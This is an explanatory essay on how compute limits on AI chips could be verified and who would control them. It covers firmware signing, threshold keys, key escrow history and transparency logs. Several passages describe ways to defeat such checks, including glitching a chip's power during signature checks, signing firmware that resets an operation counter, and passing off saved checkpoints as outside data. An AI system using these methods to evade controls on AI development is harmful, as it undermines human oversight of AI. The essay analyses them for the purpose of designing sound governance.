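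Because the two governments had equal votes, neither could change the question inspections were meant to answer once it had gained access. Both handled the equipment, so each had a chance to catch the other tampering. Either could also leave the treaty, which encouraged restraint because a side that pushed for too much might lose its own inspections. But the freedom to leave made the rules fragile once a government resented the treaty more than it valued access, as Russia's suspension showed.

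Working relationships helped with everyday problems. The Moscow Times (2012) quotes one participant as saying that a generation of officers and defence workers on both sides had "grown up together". George Connell, an early American commander at Votkinsk and one of the experts who reviewed CargoScan, said he respected the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with. After a dispute had reached two foreign ministers, people like these settled it in five days of discussion.

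An AI agreement between states could copy most of this. The United States and China could give each other equal numbers of inspections, sign every screening program jointly and test each other's hardware. The treaties are a weaker model for protecting the companies and people whose data the inspectors would check. In the nuclear treaties, the governments were mainly protecting their own secrets, so a government that agreed to a disclosure mostly exposed its own. A government that negotiated checks on AI logs would be giving away the secrets of companies and users. It might even welcome a more intrusive rule if the results included information about its own citizens that it could not otherwise get.

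The Chemical Weapons Convention had a milder version of this problem. Chemical companies had no vote, but they advised governments during the negotiations and took part in trial inspections. Managed access also gave them a way to protect their products. AI developers could probably get a similar role. Their users would find it much harder, even though an AI company's logs contain users' own words, while a chemical sample reveals little about a factory's customers.

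## Who can change the checks built into AI chips?

A check built into an AI chip is a program, which someone can replace years after the chip is sold. Anyone who can make the chip accept a replacement can change what the check tests for, while the cryptography protecting the result still works. Before a New START inspection, by contrast, the host country could partly dismantle the visitors' neutron detector to examine it, and a detector that passed would work the same way the next day.

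### How a chip decides what to run

An AI chip contains several pieces of firmware, the low-level code that operates its hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the technical companion to their report on treaties, describe two protections for it. Secure boot makes a chip run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection makes it reject old versions. In a typical chip, they work like this:

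1. The manufacturer generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the firmware signing key secret and fixes the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory.
2. To release new firmware, the manufacturer computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with the secret key. Changing a single character of the file would change the hash, so the signature would no longer match.
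3. When the chip powers on, a small permanent program runs before anything else. It recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip loads the firmware, which can check the next piece of software in the same way. Otherwise, the firmware does not run.
5. The chip also compares the firmware's version number with a number in secure memory. Without this step, an attacker could install an old version that had a genuine signature and a known flaw.

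A valid signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the code does. If the 20,000-chip cluster relied on firmware to count its operations, for example, the key holder could sign a version that resets the counter whenever engineers restart a model. Every chip would accept it, and the cluster's recorded total would stay below the 10^26 threshold. Attestation would expose the change only to a verifier who knew which code to expect.

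An attacker without the signing key can sometimes get past secure boot by disturbing the chip's power supply while it checks the signature, which can make an invalid signature pass. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check. Thieves have also stolen signing keys from hardware companies, and a chip cannot tell a thief's signature from the owner's.

The location of a check determines whose key protects it. Nvidia signs the firmware on its own main chips, but cloud companies can replace the network card beside them with another maker's, as Amazon has done. A check on that card would depend on the card maker's key. Petrie and Aarne would prefer a dedicated component with an open design, but they estimate that chips with one built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development. Governments that want checks sooner would need to retrofit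 parts or use existing firmware and software, and would often have to rely on keys that companies already hold.

### Who should hold the key?

Manufacturers normally hold the signing key for AI chips today, as they do for phones and laptops. This works well for repairs, because the engineers who understand the design can fix a flaw without asking anyone. But it would also let a company rewrite a check on its own customers, whose business it wants to keep. A government with legal power over the company might also be able to order a change.

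If a government held the key, it could tighten a check without waiting for the company. It would still need the company's help to write the firmware, since chip designs are mostly proprietary. Foreign buyers would have to accept that another state could change the checks on chips they had bought, and some would look for another supplier.

Rival states might find it easier to accept an international body as the holder of the key that approves changes to the checks. That body would have to judge code for chips it had not designed, and if the key were stolen, every member would be affected at once. Control of the key would also depend on the body's voting rules and on who appointed its staff.

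Several parties could share control, so that a chip accepts an update only if enough of them sign it. But as with shared vetoes in a treaty, the parties could then block repairs as well as abuses.

The manufacturer could instead make the check permanent. This would protect chip owners from later changes to the rules, but it would also prevent anyone from repairing the check. Suppose a permanent check blocks training runs above 10^26 operations, and better methods halve the operations needed for a given result every year. After three years, a run just under the limit could achieve what would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations when the chip was new. A security flaw would be worse, because anyone who found it could defeat the check on every chip of that design.

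Such a mistake would matter less as the chips aged. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. The flawed chips could still do less demanding work after that.

### How a flexible guarantee would change

Petrie and Aarne wrote their report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. They want the guarantee processor's rules to be updatable, but only with the approval of parties named in advance. When someone proposes an update, the processor would:

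1. compute a hash of the new firmware;
2. ignore signatures from anyone who is not on its list of authorised signers, and count each signer only once;
3. check each remaining signature against that signer's public key;
4. accept the update if at least k of the n authorised signers have signed it.

An update can change the list of signers and the number k. If five states are on the list and k is three, any three of them could approve an update that removes the other two. Petrie and Aarne mention that the approval rules can change but say little about the risk. A long-lived system would need some way to admit new members, but the same mechanism could let a temporary majority keep control permanently.

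They suggest that some updates should need more signatures than others. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a settings file within a fixed range. But changing the settings can greatly alter a check, as their own method for counting operations illustrates.

In that method, each chip logs the operations done by every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and sends the log along with any data it passes on. The log has a separate entry for each chip, to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

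This largely avoids the argument over what counts as one training run, because the log follows the data. A developer could still try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and passing it off later as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or make the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, they calculate that reaching 10^27 through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. If the signers cut the wait to one day, the delays would add up to about ten days. The counter would be just as accurate and the limit would still be 10^26, but the check would do little to stop a larger run.

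An approved update still has to be installed on the chips. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary installation good enough if a chip only provides proof about past work, because its certificate would identify the rules it had applied. If the chip has to enforce the rules, an owner could avoid an update by not installing it. They suggest that such chips should stop working unless they regularly receive a licence specifying the oldest version of the rules they may use.

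An owner with a three-month licence could delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but burden operators more. Chips without an internet connection could receive licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The licence issuer could shut down chips by withholding licences, even if it had no power to write the rules.

Owners might want protection against the signers changing the rules. Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback version of the rules that the signers could never revoke, but that would make the chip run more slowly. If the chip still ran too fast, owners could ignore new rules, and if it ran too slowly, the fallback would be of little use to them. Nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation.

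Owners and inspectors would also need to trust the processor itself. Its designers could publish the design and let experts compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Alternatively, each device could carry three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, though adding suppliers might make it easier for one of them to sabotage the device. A signature proves that a party approved one update, but it is hard to prove that the party did not secretly sign another. Publishing every approved version would help outsiders notice a chip running something else.

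### The backdoor dispute

In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. When it announced new monitoring software that December, it repeated that its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. In a statement carried by Wccftech, it added that no feature allowed Nvidia or "a remote actor" to disable the GPUs.

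The denial may well be true, but outsiders have trouble checking it because much of the firmware is proprietary. It also covers only the chips as they are now. Nvidia could later sign firmware that did more, although it would have to persuade or compel operators to install it. A Chinese operator could refuse every update, but would then miss security fixes.

### The Chip Security Act

While Nvidia was denying that its chips could track anyone, American lawmakers were trying to require tracking. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to China. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying where exported chips are. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

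The House committee's version left the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise but quotes the bill's text, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the permitted mechanisms include software, firmware, hardware and physical security. Commerce would have up to a year after the law took effect to require one, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Congress would therefore decide the purpose of the check, while officials would decide most of what it revealed. If they chose firmware, they would need whichever company held the signing key to sign it.

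Checks could use inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, and each would reveal different things. Rehman objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler would have time to move chips. Location signals would be harder to evade, but whoever received them would learn much more about where companies keep their equipment.

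The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when a journalist asked it to confirm his account.

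By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott approved attaching it and two related bills to the annual defence package. His was the last consent the bill needed for that step. The final text had not been released, and both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century.

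The act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to go further next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that his new bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before running. This resembles the licensing scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe. If the bill became law, Nvidia could hardly keep saying that its chips had no kill switch, whoever controlled the licences.

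### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out computing power on its chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

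Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres run efficiently. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol for official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Within weeks, Nvidia had extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. Nvidia needed no outside vote for any of these steps, although pressure from Congress clearly played a part.

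A small program called an agent runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. It reports data such as power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and software versions. Nvidia says the program collects only data about the machines and cannot change their settings. Customers see the results on a dashboard and can download reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the software estimates a chip's location from this data and from network delays, but that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location.

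The customer controls much of what leaves its servers. Nvidia's *Configuration* page says that by default the agent sends health data every minute, lists the hardware every hour and performs attestation once a day. The customer can drop whole categories of data, turn off the inventory or attestation, or save the output to local files instead of sending it. Nvidia (2026) has also published the agent's code under a licence that lets anyone read and modify it. This is good for privacy because customers can see what the agent collects, but it could weaken a check on a customer with something to hide.

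Nvidia could forbid neoclouds from changing these settings, but Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet said when the obligation would begin, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which might catch an operator whose reports looked fine because it had switched off the checks that would have revealed problems.

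The attestation is harder for a customer to fake. The chip signs measurements of its firmware with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's verification service then compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. If Nvidia changed a check in the firmware, signed the new version and added its reference values, the chips would still pass. The system therefore helps Nvidia catch customers who tamper with their chips, but it is much less useful to a customer or foreign government that wants to know whether Nvidia has changed something.

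Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of restricted chips, including the older A100 and H100, through regional trade routes. Fleet Intelligence cannot perform attestation on either model. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese company could rent time on a chip that never left Malaysia. Nvidia says it will address this by applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.

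Nvidia is also creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board. The chief security officer and a new head of national security will report to Huang as well. Infobae cites a Reuters comment that this could raise concerns about concentrating power in him. On 17 November, the board set up a committee on national security and export controls. This gives compliance staff another body to report to, but the committee is still part of the company.

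### Keys that quantum computers could break

All of these arrangements depend on nobody being able to work out the secret signing key from the public one. Many chips use signature methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. The computer's owner could sign firmware as the manufacturer, regardless of who officially held the key. Petrie and Aarne want the signatures on updates to resist quantum computers, and they note that AI might speed up their development. NIST published standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024.

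Whether a chip already on the market can switch to quantum-resistant signatures depends on what its manufacturer put in permanent memory. If the start-up program there accepts only an old signature method and key, no update can replace them. The manufacturer could add a quantum-resistant check to the firmware that loads next, but an attacker who could forge the old signature could replace that firmware. Physical security would then be the main protection until the owner replaced the chip. If the manufacturer included a spare key or a second method, it could switch the chip to it and disable the old key, as long as it did both before anyone could forge a signature.

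Attestation has the same weakness. If an attacker could forge the certificates used to authenticate a chip, a verifier might receive a convincing "pass" from a computer running something other than what it reported.

Quantum computers are probably a less urgent threat to signatures than to secret messages. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a quantum computer becomes available, but a forged signature is useful only while some chip still accepts it. Most of today's AI chips may no longer be used for frontier work by then. The risk is greater for checks that have to last, such as those in a long treaty, and greatest for checks designed to be impossible to update.

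## Can requiring several parties' consent keep the questions from being changed?

Petrie and Aarne would let a chip accept a new rule once any k of its n authorised signers had approved it. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme, but the idea is much older than computers. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* compares it to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys. The mathematics almost perfectly ensures that fewer than k signers cannot approve a change, so most of the ways a scheme can fail involve the people who hold the keys.

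### Splitting a secret

Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret among several people in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To let any three of five people recover a secret, a dealer chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value, then gives each person a different point elsewhere on the curve.

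Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 2 and 5, and writes

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 5x².

All results are remainders after division by 13. Since f(1) = 14, holder 1 receives 1. Holders 2 to 5 receive 5, 6, 4 and 12. For any parabola, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the first three holders can compute 3 − 15 + 6 = −6 and add 13 to get f(0) = 7. Any other three holders can do the same with different weights.

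Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 2 can work out that it is one more than holder 3's share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 12, so all 13 possible secrets remain equally likely. Real systems work the same way with numbers more than 70 digits long.

If the secret is a signing key, whoever combines three holders' shares learns the whole key and can sign the next change alone.

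### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature avoids that problem because the holders never put the key together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one widely studied version, also known as RFC 9591. It builds on an ordinary signature method named after Claus Schnorr. A signer with secret key s picks a fresh random number r, derives a number c from a hash that covers the message, and computes

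z = r + c·s.

The signature consists of z and a disguised form of r, and anyone with the public key can check it. Since s is a weighted sum of the holders' shares, each holder can compute part of z separately.

Suppose the first three holders above want to approve a new query whose hash gives c = 2, and they pick the random numbers 4, 1 and 3.

1. Holder 1 computes 4 + 2 × 3 × 1 = 10.
2. Holder 2 computes 1 + 2 × (−3) × 5 = −29, which leaves a remainder of 10.
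3. Holder 3 computes 3 + 2 × 1 × 6 = 15, which leaves 2.
4. Anyone can add the three results to get 22, which leaves 9.

A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 8 would have computed 8 + 2 × 7 = 22, which is also 9 modulo 13. The random numbers mask the shares, so nobody has learned the key. If someone later altered the query, c would change and the signature would no longer be valid. FROST also gives each holder a second random number, which stops a dishonest holder from forging a signature by running many signing sessions at once.

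The key can still leak when it is created. The specification does not require a particular method, and its example uses a trusted dealer, who knows the whole key at the start. A dealer who kept a copy could approve new queries alone for as long as the key lasted, and the signatures would look the same as genuine ones. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. Each holder picks a random number and distributes shares of it to the group. The key is the sum of these numbers, but nobody ever calculates that sum.

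A threshold signature also hides who consented, because the chip or program that checks it receives one signature under one public key, whichever three of the five holders signed. The guarantee processor would check each signer's signature separately, which takes more work but leaves a record of who signed. That seems the better choice for disclosure rules, because people affected by a bad query could find out who had approved it.

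### Five holders

Connolly and colleagues list two benefits of sharing a key, better distribution of trust and redundancy, and the choice of k trades one against the other. Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance of capture, meaning that someone else gains control of the share through theft, bribery or a legal order. If the chances are independent, a scheme that needs three holders falls with probability

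10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Now suppose that each holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the others need her. The scheme stalls if more than 5 − k holders are missing.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that an attacker captures enough | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
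| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Someone who mainly fears abuse would require four or five holders to consent, while someone who mainly fears being stuck with a broken check would require two or three. A holder who refuses on principle counts as unavailable, just like one who has lost her smart card. Requiring every holder's consent therefore protects best against bad changes but also makes good ones hardest to pass.

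The figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. If three of the five answer to one government, and that government has a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands, the scheme has a 10% chance of failing, the same as with one holder. If only two answer to it, the chance is about 2.8%. A shared weakness also raises the risk. If all five store their shares on the same model of device, a 1% chance that somebody finds a flaw in it roughly doubles the risk, to 1.8%.

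Even these calculations overstate the protection offered by a scheme with three holders under one government, because they assume that someone other than the government is trying to change the question. If the government wants to change the question, it can tell its three holders to sign.

### Clipper's two agents

The US government built a scheme with this weakness in the 1990s. Its Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. The government would store a permanent key in each chip and split a copy between two "escrow agents" so that neither could use it alone. NIST (1994), the standards agency, told a Senate subcommittee that one agent's component "provides no information about the chip unique key".

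In February 1994, the Department of Justice (1994) announced that Attorney General Janet Reno had chosen two government bodies as the agents. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sets Rules for Eavesdropping Technology* (1994) identified them as NIST itself and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division.

1. The investigator recorded the call, including a block of data that the chip sent at the start.
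2. A "family key" common to all the chips unlocked that block. It contained the chip's serial number and the key to the call, which was still encrypted with the chip's own key.
3. The investigator sent the serial number to both agents and certified that she had legal authority for the wiretap.
4. The agents released their halves, and she combined them to decrypt the call.

The split offered good protection against thieves. A burglar who copied the Treasury's database would have had nothing usable, and both agents had to keep detailed records of every release. But the agents had no duty to check whether a certification was true, and they worked in the executive branch, as did the federal investigators who would ask them for keys.

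The attorney general also wrote the release procedures and could amend them without public notice. A president who wanted the keys could have directed her to change the procedures, and both agents would then have been following the rules when they handed over the keys. The procedures stated that they gave no rights to people whose calls the government intercepted. NIST described a similar split for the family key, which combined two numbers held "respectively, by the Department of Justice and the FBI", although the FBI is part of the Department of Justice.

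By June 1994, a government working group was looking for alternative agents outside the Cabinet departments, according to NIST. Others had suggested adding a third agent from the judiciary or the private sector, or letting users choose their own agents. A court whose share was also required would have been a real obstacle to a president if it examined each request. Clipper never became popular, so the government did not have to decide whether to change the agents.

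### The cryptographers who locked themselves out

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) chose key holders who were hard to corrupt, but it needed all of them to count the votes and cancelled an election after a key was lost. Turner (2025) reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that IACR members voted between 17 October and 16 November 2025 to fill three director and four officer positions. The online voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to count them.

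Two of the three trustees uploaded their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his, so nobody could read the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that the design was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to learn the outcome or the contents of individual votes. The association cancelled the election and ran it again with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December, this time requiring only two of the three trustees to decrypt the result.

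If each trustee had a 2% chance of losing a key, the original arrangement would have failed 5.9% of the time and the new one about 0.1% of the time. But any two trustees could now read the votes, which heise online's *WTF* describes as slightly weakening the security system. The change seems worthwhile for a learned society, whose members are probably more likely to lose a key than to conspire, and whose voters could vote again. A body that lost the power to update a check on AI chips would find it much harder to start over.

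Michel Abdalla, the association's sitting president, replaced Yung. The presidency was among the posts up for election (IACR, 2025). Board minutes show that the president had also been setting up the election committee, whose members served as the trustees (IACR, 2025), so the official who assembled the group of key holders became one of them. Nothing suggests that he misused the position, and the association needed somebody quickly. But outsiders would object if a company's chief executive replaced an absent member of the panel that controlled questions about the company, and the threshold software would not prevent it.

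The association's leaders also did not need the trustees' keys to lower the number of keyholders required from three to two. They changed it between elections, along with the written procedures for handling keys, and the software enforced whatever number they chose.

### Volunteers at the root of the internet

A larger scheme has worked for more than a decade in the domain name system, which turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address. The system has a master key that is used to authenticate its top-level directory, the root. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, uses this key about four times a year in ceremonies at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven assigned volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must take part so that their smart cards can activate the device that holds the key. Recovering the key from its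 backup would require five of the seven other people who hold shares for that purpose. ICANN publishes the script for each ceremony and streams it live.

The volunteers check that ICANN follows the script, but they have no say in what the directory contains. Similarly, the key holders for an AI check could guard the signing device carefully without judging the question they were signing. Their consent would show that the approved program had been installed, but someone else would have chosen the question.

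Emergencies have also disrupted the ceremonies. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed one by a few days. By April, the pandemic had stopped most of the volunteers from travelling, so several sent their credentials to ICANN, whose staff used them while the volunteers watched online. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, in case the restrictions lasted. This was a sensible response, carried out in public, but it left ICANN's own employees with enough credentials in the room to meet the threshold by themselves.

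### Agencies that must act on every query

Clipper's agents had no further part in a wiretap after releasing a key. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum designed protocols that keep several agencies involved until the answer is produced. One of them, the 2014 protocol that Garfinkel described in his talk, finds the phones that were near all three banks in a series of robberies.

1. The phone companies encrypt each number in their records with the agencies' public keys. No agency can read the lists unless all of the others help.
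2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption, adds a different kind of lock, and shuffles the list. The new locks turn identical phone numbers into identical codes, whatever order the agencies apply them in.
3. After every agency has had its turn, the codes that appear in all three lists stand out, although nobody can yet tell whose phones they represent.
4. The agencies count the matches. If there are few enough to fit the purpose of the search, each removes its lock from the matching codes, and only those numbers become readable.

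An agency can refuse at any stage, and refusing at step 4 is especially useful. If police expected one or two names and the protocol found 400, any agency could stop the search before anyone learned the names. OpenMined's 2024 enclave pilot had no equivalent step.

The trio also designed a protocol for contact chaining, in which investigators start with a suspect's phone and find the people he called, then the people they called. If everyone has 100 contacts, two steps can reach 10,000 people and three steps a million. The protocol therefore limits the number of steps and does not continue through phones with very many contacts, since otherwise one call to a pizzeria would bring in all its customers. The agencies enforce these limits, which are part of the disclosure rule, but somebody has to decide how many steps a crime justifies.

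Both protocols need every agency to take part, as the IACR's first election needed every trustee, so one agency's lost key could halt an investigation. The codes do not show whether the lists came from robberies or demonstrations, so an agency that wanted to protect protesters would need reliable information from the police, the phone companies or the judge about where and when the phone companies had collected them. Drexler's limited query budget would reduce the damage if the agencies were fooled, but it would not help them recognise an improper search.

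### Choosing and replacing the holders

Key holders will be independent only if whoever chooses them wants them to be. The body that writes a disclosure rule often knows best who is competent to hold a key, but it also has the most to gain from choosing holders who agree with it. One remedy is to have several bodies appoint one holder each. A developer, a regulator, a court, a foreign government and a consumer group would be unlikely to take orders from the same person, but they would probably disagree so often that requiring four of the five to consent would lead to deadlock.

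Holders also retire, die and change employers. In Shamir's scheme, a departing holder cannot prove that she has destroyed her share. The remaining holders can issue new shares by adding to the original curve a random one that crosses the vertical axis at zero. The secret stays the same, but an old share no longer combines with the new ones.

Renewing the shares matters a great deal over a long agreement. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance every year of having her share stolen. If nobody renews the shares, a thief who keeps collecting them has about a 32% chance of obtaining three within ten years. If the shares are renewed every year, and holders have recovered from any theft by each renewal, the chance falls to about 1.2%. Renewal protects less well against the holders themselves, because three who kept their shares from the same year could still combine them. Changing the key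 would make those old shares useless, if the chips or programs that check the key could accept a new one.

NIST told the senators that nobody could re-key a Clipper chip, because a user who could replace its key might defeat the wiretap feature. Someone who learned that investigators had obtained her chip's key could either buy a new device or trust the investigators to have deleted the key.

### Emergencies and first drafts

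Most schemes need a faster route for emergencies, and a faster route usually involves fewer people. If three of five holders must approve an ordinary change, but two can declare an emergency and approve the change themselves, an attacker needs to capture only two holders. This raises the risk in the table above from 0.9% to 8.1%. Clipper's procedures had a similar gap. American law allowed some urgent wiretaps without a warrant, and the officer who wanted the key would also have judged whether the situation was urgent.

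Emergency approvals could expire after a week unless the usual number of holders confirmed them. That would work well for a change that blocks something, such as a new limit on training runs, because the limit can be lifted. It would work less well for a change that reveals something, such as a company's logs, because inspectors would still know what they had read after the approval expired.

The holders also start from a version that someone else wrote. The National Security Agency designed Clipper's encryption method, which stayed secret, and the Clinton administration issued the standard without a vote in Congress. The Justice Department then ordered 9,000 Clipper telephones with money from seized assets, which needed no appropriation. The public could comment on the standard but could not read its most important part. More independent escrow agents would have made the release rules harder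 to abuse, but Congress still would not have approved the system.

A high threshold also protects any loophole in the first version. If four of five holders must approve a change, two who benefit from the loophole can keep it. An expiry date would prevent this, because the check would lapse unless four holders renewed it. But the same two could then end the check by refusing to renew it, and a developer under inspection might prefer that to the loophole.

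The rule-setters could send deadlocks to an outside body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention sends disputed changes to a conference of all its members. That would stop two holders from blocking changes to the rule or ending it. But the outside body would then decide any question the holders could not agree on, and two holders who expected it to take their side would have little reason to compromise with the other three.

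## What can public logs of audit code and rules show?

The people who hold the keys to a check on AI chips can approve a new version without telling anyone outside their group. If they had to enter every version in a public, append-only log, the people the check affects could at least find out that it had changed. The operator of such a log can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one without detection. Web browsers have relied on these logs for years to catch fraudulent websites, and Apple uses one for the software that runs some of its AI.

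### One hash for a whole history

A log's operator could show that it had altered nothing by sending everyone a full copy every day, but that would be impractical with millions of entries. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces the whole log to a single hash. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The operator hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes neighbouring results together in pairs, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
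3. It pairs those in the same way to get h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes these two together to get the root, then signs the root along with the date and the number of entries.

Altering any entry would change every hash above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose entry 6 is a program that a regulator uses to question AI companies, and a company wants to check that the regulator logged it. The company has the program and the signed root, and the operator sends it h5, h78 and h1234. The company hashes the program to get h6, combines that with h5 to get h56, then with h78 to get h5678, and finally with h1234. If the result equals the root, the program is in the log. The proof takes three hashes because the tree has three levels above the entries. Doubling the number of entries adds one level, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes about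 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one. Suppose the company saved the root when the log had only six entries. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the company checks that

old root = H(h1234, h56)
new root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78)),

where H is the hash function. If both equations hold, the first six entries have not changed. An operator that had rewritten entry 2 would have a different h1234, and could not satisfy both equations without breaking the hash function.

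### Unwanted certificates

Certificate Transparency is the largest working system of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to the bank's website. Many companies, called certificate authorities, can issue one for almost any site. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and the major browsers now reject certificates without enough of these promises.

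In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, a security company that owned the issuing authority, said its staff had created the certificate for testing and reported 23 such certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec then counted another 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. After further problems emerged in 2017, Google phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

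The logs did not stop Symantec from issuing false certificates. Google could act on what it found because it owned the domain, employed people who understood certificates, and made a browser that could reject them. The owner of a small website might also have spotted a false certificate, but would have had to persuade browser makers to act.

Even skilled readers can miss an entry in a public log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare sells alerts about new certificates to its customers, but it did not learn of these until September 2025. It admitted that its monitoring had not covered certificates for numerical addresses.

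Browsers require promises from more than one log partly because logs can fail. In 2021, a flipped bit corrupted an entry in a log run by DigiCert, another authority. The entries no longer matched the root that DigiCert had signed, so the log had to stop accepting certificates.

A log's operator could also lie by keeping two trees. It could show a victim's browser the root of a tree that includes a false certificate and show the website's owner the root of a tree that leaves it out. Inclusion and consistency proofs would succeed within each tree, so neither person would notice the lie alone, but they would discover it if they compared roots for the same number of entries. That is why the system needs independent monitors who exchange what they have seen, and why browsers want logs with different operators. Some newer logs also ask outside witnesses to sign each root after checking it against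 the last one they signed. Without such witnesses, a regulator that ran the only log of its own audit programs could show companies one history and the public another.

### Apple's listed software

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle itself. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Apple's promise to publish every production version of the software and to record each one in an "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log". A phone will send its data only to a server that can attest to running software in that log. Apple therefore cannot send one user's requests to a server running a special version without listing that version where researchers can find it.

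In the post introducing Private Cloud Compute, Apple allows up to 90 days between logging a version of the software and publishing it. For part of that time, outsiders may know that something has changed without being able to examine it.

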